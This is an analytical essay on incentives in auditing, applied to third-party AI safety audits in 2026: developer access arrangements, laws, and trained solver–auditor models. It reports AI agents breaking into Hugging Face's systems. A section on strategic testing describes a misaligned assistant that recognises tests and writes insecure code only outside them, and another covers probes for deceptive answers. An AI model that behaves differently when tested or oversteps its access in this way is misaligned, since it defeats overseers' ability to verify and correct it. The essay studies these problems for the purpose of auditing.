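For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also trained the pair with two fixed sets of rewards, and trained a solver without an auditor. They tested each version eight times on each of 200 new problems. Before training, the solver gave wrong answers in 61.9% of attempts. Training with changing rewards reduced this to 28.6%. The rate barely changed with the two fixed sets (59.8% and 60.8%) or when the solver was trained alone (62.2%).

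The solver also gave fewer wrong answers on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. Its wrong-answer rate was 0.5675, compared with 0.84 under the simpler of the two fixed sets of rewards. But it declined to answer much more often, and it solved fewer problems than the version with those fixed rewards. Its total score was also lower than the original, untrained model's.

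A solver can easily avoid mistakes by declining to answer. In a separate run, Agarwal and colleagues gave a solver without an auditor a small reward for declining, and it declined 97.5 per cent of the time. The solver trained with changing rewards was more selective, and declined some of the problems it was least able to solve. When the experimenters forced it to answer the new problems it had declined, it got 86 per cent of them wrong, compared with 58 per cent when forced to answer every problem. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 99 and 85 per cent.

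### Did the auditor stop because the solver was honest?

Partway through training with one of the fixed sets of rewards, the auditor stayed silent on 99.7 per cent of the answers it saw. Agarwal and colleagues present this as the problem their theory predicts, in which a solver that looks safer removes the auditor's incentive to check.

That explanation only partly fits, because about 60 per cent of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end of training, so an auditor that could easily spot mistakes would have had plenty to find. More likely, this auditor wasn't good enough at testing code to gain from checking. It received a reward of 1 for exposing a bug, but a penalty of 1 for a test that wrongly failed correct code and 2 for an invalid test. Staying silent carried no penalty, and brought a reward of 0.05 when the code was correct.

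For example, suppose 60 per cent of answers are wrong, and the auditor's tests expose 30 per cent of the wrong answers but also fail 30 per cent of the correct ones. The auditor loses 0.15 for a useless test on wrong code. On average, writing a test earns slightly less than zero, while staying silent earns 0.02. The auditor therefore stops checking even though most answers are wrong. This is closer to the case in which the reward is too small to justify checking than to the case in which the audited party is honest and there is nothing to find.

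The other fixed set of rewards kept the auditor active but gave the solver no reason to be careful. The solver earned nothing for a wrong answer, whether or not the auditor caught it, and nothing for declining to answer, so it lost nothing by guessing. The experiment shows that these two fixed sets worked badly, but it doesn't show that all fixed rewards do.

It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. The controller used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were almost equal. Simply rotating the rewards might have worked as well, but none of the comparisons tested this. Each method had only one full training run, so some of the difference between methods could be luck.

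Most of the improvement came from the solver. When Agarwal and colleagues paired the final solver with the untrained auditor, the pair scored 0.18, compared with −0.05 when neither model had any training. The solver's behaviour was fixed in this test, so it stayed cautious with a worse auditor. It might have become careless only after further training, whereas a factory owner who learns that the auditor has become careless can start lying the next day.

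### Which predictions hold

The table sets the main predictions against this evidence.

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger fine reduces checking | Rauhut, laboratory | Holds, but the effect is about a quarter of the predicted size |
| A larger fine doesn't reduce violations | Rauhut, laboratory | Fails, at least over 15 rounds |
| A larger reward for inspectors reduces violations | Rauhut, laboratory | Holds |
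| A larger reward for inspectors doesn't increase checking | Rauhut, laboratory | Fails |
| Cheaper checks reduce lying | Danish tax audits | Fits the evidence |
| Auditors do little work if nobody checks it and their clients can replace them | Duflo and colleagues, field trial | Holds |
| Back-checks and suitable pay make auditors more honest | Duflo and colleagues, field trial | Holds for the whole package |
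| Auditors stop checking when reports become honest | Agarwal and colleagues, trained models | Not properly tested |

The models are most reliable when predicting how people respond to their own incentives, and less reliable when a prediction requires people to work out the other side's incentives and adjust fully to them. This makes larger fines more attractive to a regulator than Tsebelis's argument suggests, although the benefit may shrink as auditors learn that they are finding fewer violations.

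The theory's central prediction has been tested least. In Rauhut's experiments theft never became rare, and in Gujarat more than 40 per cent of the back-check readings under the old system were over the limit, so auditors there always had something to find. Researchers could test the prediction directly by paying auditors only for findings in an industry where almost every report is true, and measuring their effort over several years. They could also plant violations for half of the auditors to see whether those auditors' effort lasts longer.

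## How are third-party AI safety audits arranged in 2026?

The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing or paying their auditors. Companies that develop the most advanced AI still choose their own safety auditors and decide most of what those auditors can see.

Auditors gained much more access in autumn 2026. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

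### Testing, verifying and judging

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" systems are those no more than a year behind the best available. The audit covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions.

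OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments more narrowly, as model evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. In practice, outside assessors do three different jobs, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done all of them.

The simplest job for a third-party auditor is running tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. OpenAI let METR use the finished model and a "railfree" version, and read the raw reasoning the model writes before it answers. Even here, the result depended heavily on how METR chose to analyse the runs. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

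An assessor can also verify a claim that the developer has already made. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the conclusions in Anthropic's August risk report about AI that carries out AI research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

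An auditor's broadest task is to judge how dangerous a company's activities are overall. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR assessed the companies instead of individual models, and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals whether or not anyone releases a new product. The participants decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

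Checking effort is easier to see in a test than in a judgement about overall risk, because a test leaves scores and transcripts that a second assessor could review. The judgement depends on which documents the assessor asked for, which explanations they accepted and what they failed to think of, and little of this leaves a record.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for verification. Developers rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers do report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but the model may have learned during training to do well on those tests. The emissions auditor's checks always reveal the truth, but a safety auditor may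 check diligently and still not know whether a system is safe.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, the best existing practice |
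| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter | No |

Auditors should get more access at higher audit levels. Depending on the audit's scope, this can include the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, meeting minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it.

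The time an audit takes is harder to deal with, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes a model. One proposal is therefore to combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

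A higher level lets a careful auditor discover more but doesn't ensure that the auditor is careful. Brundage and colleagues try to address carelessness separately, by asking for standardised, traceable procedures and a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic selected METR for its closest partnership. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

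The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that the architecture could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it generally tries to share such details when the work requires them. METR keeps the team separate, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from developers such as Anthropic, but they give it access to models and tokens (credits for using them), as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so it would lose resources if a developer stopped cooperating. In the formula for the finding bonus, this loss is part of R, the income an auditor gives up by exposing a client. The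 loss is probably small compared with an audit firm's fees, and METR would also lose donors and credibility if it seemed lenient.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. This arrangement is much more independent than the June evaluation, which OpenAI had to approve.

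Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the second tier see less than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the first, the lowest, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

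### What redactions can remove

A separate project shows how much a company can remove from a report without changing its conclusion. Between mid-August and late October, METR used internal data and employee interviews to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The terms of that project allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this removal, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

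Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

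METR saw hard evidence, but most of its readers have only METR's word for what it showed. If METR had read the data carelessly, an outsider would have little chance of noticing. Anthropic could notice, but would have no reason to complain about a mistake in its favour.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI chose all of them, and each works on its own terms.

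| Assessor | Task | Length and access | Limits on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm most information from conversations with staff |
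| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first assessment covers only one run |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
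| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of a third-party audit agreement. The nonprofit and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

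Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods, which can delay publication. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. A blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms of Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

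An employee's remark is soft evidence, and this rule lets OpenAI decide whether to make it firmer by confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers may reasonably become suspicious, since a company would normally confirm good news. But they can't be sure the news is bad, because OpenAI might also refuse to confirm a harmless remark that contains a trade secret.

### Access to people

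Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerns assessors' access to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what outsiders have missed.

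OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason for firing them was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz points out that the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking. He also notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

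The Hugging Face investigation shows how limited time can weaken an audit. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong and overconfident.

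The investigators disclosed this. Without the disclosure, a reader who knew that three experts had spent six days on site would not have known how much of the evidence a person had read. As AI agents take over more of the reading, the number of days or staff will probably become an even worse measure of checking effort.

### After a bad finding

METR has already criticised a developer that gave it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey on model use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the way its questions divided up the answers. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report rested substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not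 reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic kept working with METR after this criticism and gave it more access in October. This is encouraging, because a company that wanted lenient auditors would have replaced METR. But this is only one case, and the criticism was that the arguments for a low risk were weak. It would be a harder test of the relationship if METR found that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

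Such a finding would not force either company to withdraw the model, because the arrangements are voluntary and the assessors cannot give orders. The main sanction is publicity. After METR's November assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and take new steps on safety and security. At OpenAI, Transluce's complete findings, including problems in internal models that it can't describe publicly, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can halt a model's release.

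Bad findings may also have legal consequences. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Possible lawsuits give developers more reason to be careful, but also to keep evidence out of published reports.

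Transluce's published terms don't reward it for finding a problem or penalize it for missing one. Nobody has promised to plant faults in the tests or records it reviews, or to repeat a sample of its work. Its effort therefore has to come from its mission and its wish to be trusted, which may be strong motives but aren't created by the contract.

### Government testers

Government institutes offer an alternative funded by taxpayers, so they don't depend on developers for income. The UK AI Security Institute has its own technical staff and tests advanced models. The United States has a smaller counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within its standards agency. These institutes still largely depend on developers for access to models before release, which companies have mostly given through voluntary agreements.

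These institutes are not fully separate from private assessors. METR says on its website that it has a partnership with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises developers under European law.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs the code, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

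Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. For example, a developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. This duty to test models is much narrower than an audit of the whole company. The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They found that outside evaluators often get little time, limited information and restricted use of the model.

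California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

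SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by disclosing that no outsider was involved. Earlier drafts of the bill required an audit, but legislators removed the requirement. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not assign anyone to look for them. It also protects employees who report dangers.

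New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the Act does not require developers to hire an outside auditor.

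Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. Under it, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers. Certification would have been optional, but certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection would give developers a reason to seek an audit, but it might also lead them to look for the most lenient certifier.

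The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, also relies on private checkers, which it calls licensed verification organisations. A licence can make a checker careful if the government is willing to revoke it, as in the 1989 model of auditors who earn high profits. That threat works only if someone finds out when a licensed organisation has done its job badly.

None of the laws in force specifies how much effort an auditor must make. A future rule could require a minimum number of days on site, access to particular records, or a second team to repeat part of the work, all of which an outsider can confirm. The closest thing to such a rule now is AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for assessments. Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI.

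## How do AI safety audits differ from financial and tax audits?

Company accounts, tax returns and AI safety reports all raise the same problem as the emissions example. The table compares the three kinds of audit by the quantities in the model. Its entries are rough, and several for AI are guesses because nobody has measured those quantities.

| | Financial audit | Tax audit | AI safety audit |
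|---|---|---|---|
| How often the state is bad (q) | Uncommon, but there are cases every year | Common where only the taxpayer reports the income | Unknown, and probably low for the most dangerous faults |
| Gain from a false clean report (G) | Cheaper loans, higher share price | The tax saved | Earlier release, fewer restrictions |
| Penalty (F) | Fines, lawsuits, sometimes prison | Unpaid tax plus a fine | Mostly bad publicity, with small fines or none |
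| Cost of a check (c) | Moderate, because methods are standard | Almost nothing if a third party also reports the income | High, because most assessments are custom-made |
| Auditor's finding bonus (b) | Avoided liability, minus the fees a client might withdraw | The tax and fine that the authority collects | Often no payment, only mission and reputation |
| Does a check settle the truth? | Usually, except for estimates | Usually | Often not |
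| Do missed errors surface later? | Often, for example in a bankruptcy | Sometimes | Perhaps never, or only in a disaster |
| Similar cases | Thousands of companies | Millions of taxpayers | A handful of developers |
| Who controls access? | Mostly the law | Mostly the law | Mostly the developer |

### What accountants and tax inspectors can rely on

Companies keep their accounts in a standard form, and shared rules define what counts as an error. An auditor who doubts a bank balance can ask the bank. If the auditor misses a fraud, it may come to light when the company runs out of money, and the auditor may then have to pay damages. American audit firms also know that an inspector may review their work. In the formula b = w + dL − R, these arrangements raise d, the chance that a missed misreport comes to light, and L, what the auditor then pays. This helps offset R, the fees an auditor loses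 by exposing a client.

A tax authority doesn't depend on the taxpayer for its income, and it collects money when it finds evasion. It can demand records and choose whom to audit. Reports from employers and banks, as in Denmark, can let it check most returns with almost no effort. Because it receives millions of returns, it can also audit a random sample to estimate how much evasion it is missing.

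Some parts of an AI audit, like financial and tax audits, already have established methods. Brundage and colleagues note that conventional security audits, such as hired attempts to break into a company's network, are mature and that some leading developers use them. Methods for judging risks specific to AI are much less developed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced systems.

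### Rare faults, small penalties and few developers

Suppose an AI system has a dangerous fault with probability q = 0.005, or one time in 200, and the other numbers are the same as for the factories. Even if every developer with a faulty system files a clean report, a check earns the auditor only 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 on average and costs 1. The auditor therefore doesn't check, and the developers can lie freely. This remains true for any bonus below

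c/q = 1/0.005 = 200.

When the bonus is just above 200, the auditor starts checking, but most of the lies remain. A bonus of 400 lowers the lying rate to 50 per cent. Lowering it to 4 per cent, the rate among the factories with a bonus of 100, would require a bonus nearly 5,000 times the cost of a check.

A larger penalty reduces the checking needed to deter a lie. If a developer gains G from an undetected lie and loses F when caught, the auditor must detect lies at a rate of at least G/(G + F). When G is 10, that rate is 20 per cent if F is 40, 50 per cent if F is 10, and 100 per cent if F is zero. F is zero when a developer caught lying only has to correct its report, so it can expect to gain from lying unless the auditor is certain to catch it.

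Detecting every lie also requires full access. If a developer can hide 30 per cent of possible faults from the auditor, even the most diligent auditor detects only 70 per cent of lies. The penalty must then be at least 4.3 to deter lying.

Legal penalties are small compared with the money involved. The largest fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, is less than a day's revenue for the developers the law mainly covers. If an undetected false report were worth $10 million to such a developer and the fine were its only loss, the audit would need about a 91 per cent chance of catching the lie to deter it. Lost customers and lawsuits could cost far more than the fine, but only if the finding becomes public.

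Because there are few AI developers, careless auditing can go undetected for years. Suppose five developers each publish four safety reports a year, and the probability of a bad state is q = 0.005 per report. One bad state would then occur every ten years on average. After five years, there would be a 61 per cent chance that none had occurred, in which case a careful auditor and a careless one would have the same record. But an auditor can check all 20 reports each year, and outsiders can confirm that all 20 audits took place. This makes a promise to audit every developer easier to enforce than a tax authority's promise to audit a random share of returns, although outsiders still cannot see how thorough each audit is.

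AI systems change faster than factories or accounts, so a developer may replace a system before anyone discovers what the auditor missed. Some faults appear only after release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025. Tests before release can't detect such attacks, so it would often be unclear whether the auditor had been careless.

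### When the developer does not know the state

Unlike a taxpayer, who usually knows how much they earned, an AI developer may not know whether its system is dangerous. It can therefore report that a dangerous system is safe without lying. The auditor then has to discover dangers the developer doesn't know about, instead of confirming what the developer knows.

A penalty that stops a developer from lying may not make it investigate. If the auditor checks 20 per cent of the time, a developer gains nothing on average from a false clean report. It then has no reason to hide a fault it knows about, but it also has no reason to look for others.

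Even if the auditor checks every report and never misses a fault, a developer that files without investigating has only a 0.005 chance of paying the penalty of 40. Its expected loss is 0.005 × 40 = 0.2, so it won't spend more than 0.2 to find out whether its report is true. If an investigation costs 1, the penalty has to exceed 200 to make it worthwhile. A penalty that applies only to deliberate lies would give the developer even less reason to investigate.

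Disclosure rules can also discourage testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that sellers who can test their products before selling them will decline to do so only if the law requires them to disclose what they learn.

Suppose customers would pay 100 for a system they know to be safe and nothing for an unsafe one, and that 90 per cent of systems are safe. If customers believe that a silent developer hasn't tested, they pay 90. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer can test in secret, announce a pass and collect 100, or hide a failure and still collect 90. This averages 99, so testing is profitable if it costs less than 9, and customers learn to treat silence as a sign of failure. Under an enforced disclosure rule, the developer gets 100 after a pass and nothing after a failure. This averages 90, the same as without testing, so even a small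 testing cost is enough to deter it. A law that makes developers publish their safety results may therefore also need to require the tests.

Heavier penalties for hiding results can also backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of detection rises, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. This effect seems less relevant to AI, where many of the people at risk aren't customers and don't set the price.

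Developers can also choose tests that reveal little. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that when sellers who don't know the quality of their product choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A planner could improve on this by raising the standard for a pass. In AI, people would first have to agree on what the standard should measure.

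### When a system behaves differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode during them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use this case to explain a problem with testing AI. Volkswagen's engineers intended the deception, but an AI system might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. In an earlier experiment, researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

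In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, a company gives an AI programming assistant 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. There is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant did this at random in 1 per cent of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

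That calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in real use. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code in 1% of all tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Cannot recognise tests, and picks the rate that lets it do the most damage | 37% | 27% |
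| Recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in them, but writes insecure code in 1% of other tasks | 90% | 48% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, an assistant that writes insecure code at rate r passes the tests with probability (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then does damage about 10,000r times. The product of these, the expected number of times it does damage, is largest when r is about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that passes would still write insecure code about ten times in real use. Making tests indistinguishable from real use therefore helps a great deal, but much less than the first calculation suggests.

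An AI safety audit can miss a problem even if the developer reports its results truthfully and the auditor repeats every test. If the system detects all the tests, 100,000 clean results are no more informative than 1,000. A larger bonus for finding problems then helps only if the auditor can use another kind of check, such as examining the system's internal workings.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes some progress with such checks. Researchers trained simple classifiers called *linear probes* on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

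When dangerous AI systems are rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a check of a whole system caught 95 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe ones. If one system in 200 were dangerous, only about a third of the alarms would be correct. An auditor paid a bonus for each alarm would earn most of that money from false alarms, and a developer could reasonably dispute any single finding.

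### The gap between the claims and the access

Seth and Sankarapu also compare the access that 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks assume with the access that outside verifiers have. They rank access on a five-level scale. At the lowest level, the verifier sees only a system's outputs. The next levels add documents, then some of the system's internal activity, then the full model and its training data. At the highest level, a government verifies the system using its own legal powers.

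They call the shortfall the *audit gap*. They rate three of the 21 as dependent on access that independent verifiers don't have at scale: part of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Evaluators could partly verify most of the others if developers gave them more access under controlled conditions. Singapore's AI Verify, a toolkit for testing specific properties such as bias or robustness, does best because evaluators can settle many of its claims by examining outputs.

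The ratings depend heavily on judgement. SB 53 accepts test results and documents as evidence, which evaluators can often get already. Seth and Sankarapu still give the law the worst rating because they don't think such evidence can support the safety claims behind it. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. They also judged verifiers' access from agreements from 2024 and 2025 and excluded one-off arrangements, so the gap may be smaller for the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

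One proposed remedy would allow some of the checking effort to be written into a contract. A verifier would repeat the developer's analyses of the model's internal workings in a secure computing environment, with a fixed computing budget and thresholds set in advance, and would publish the outcome even if the analyses failed. A court could establish that someone had run these computations, but would find it harder to establish whether the verifier had thought about what the computations left out. The methods also don't yet work securely on the largest models.

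### Who should do the auditing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for lessons in nine auditing systems, mostly American. Two were financial, covering companies' annual reports and securities. Three covered the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, government contractors and the power grid, and one covered large online platforms. The other three covered aircraft, radio devices and medical software.

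Public bodies did more of the auditing when the risks to outsiders were severe or uncertain, checks were costly, the information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, for example, public bodies collect and judge the evidence themselves. Private auditors do most of the work on annual reports, where Stein and colleagues consider the potential harm relatively low and the checks fairly simple.

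By this logic, governments should run the tests of AI models that involve severe risks and sensitive access, and should supervise private auditors for more routine work. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. A public auditor doesn't need to please the developer to be rehired, but a salaried official may gain no more from finding a problem than a private auditor on a flat fee. The study also describes who audits each industry without measuring how well the audits work, so the pattern is weak evidence that the same division of work would suit AI.

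### Who should hire the auditors

Several American proposals would leave most of the auditing work to government-licensed private organisations. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that competing verifiers can update their standards faster than an agency. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help developers in court.

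Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies could likewise shop around for a credit-rating agency that would approve the securities they issued. Competition between verifiers could therefore make them more lenient.

A third party could choose and pay the auditor instead, as in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, insurers, and businesses that use AI in high-risk work. They don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence about which would work.

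Independent payment reduces R but doesn't give the auditor a reason to check. An auditor paid a flat fee by a regulator still gets no finding bonus, which is why the Gujarat reform also included back-checks and pay for accuracy. The developer can still reward leniency with access. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who depend on a developer's cooperation may avoid findings that could lose them that cooperation. To remove this pressure, the law would have to guarantee access as well as payment.

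### Insurers who bear the loss

Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk also pays for mistakes. Insurers have funded safety assessments in other industries. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. American car insurers fund an institute that rates the safety of cars.

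In the model, the claim an insurer avoids serves as its bonus for finding a problem. Suppose a check costs $1 million, one system in 200 is dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 20 per cent chance of causing an insured loss during the policy. A check then saves the insurer a thousandth of the loss on average, so it is worthwhile if the loss would exceed $1 billion. Insurers can cover losses of this size, so insurance could motivate checks that few principals would pay for with a cash bonus.

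Relying on an insurer to do the checking works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a dangerous system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss that large, and the insurer had $10 billion. Stopping the system would save society $1.6 billion on average, but would save the insurer only $1 million. If one system in 200 were dangerous, the insurer would need a bonus of $200 million to start checking.

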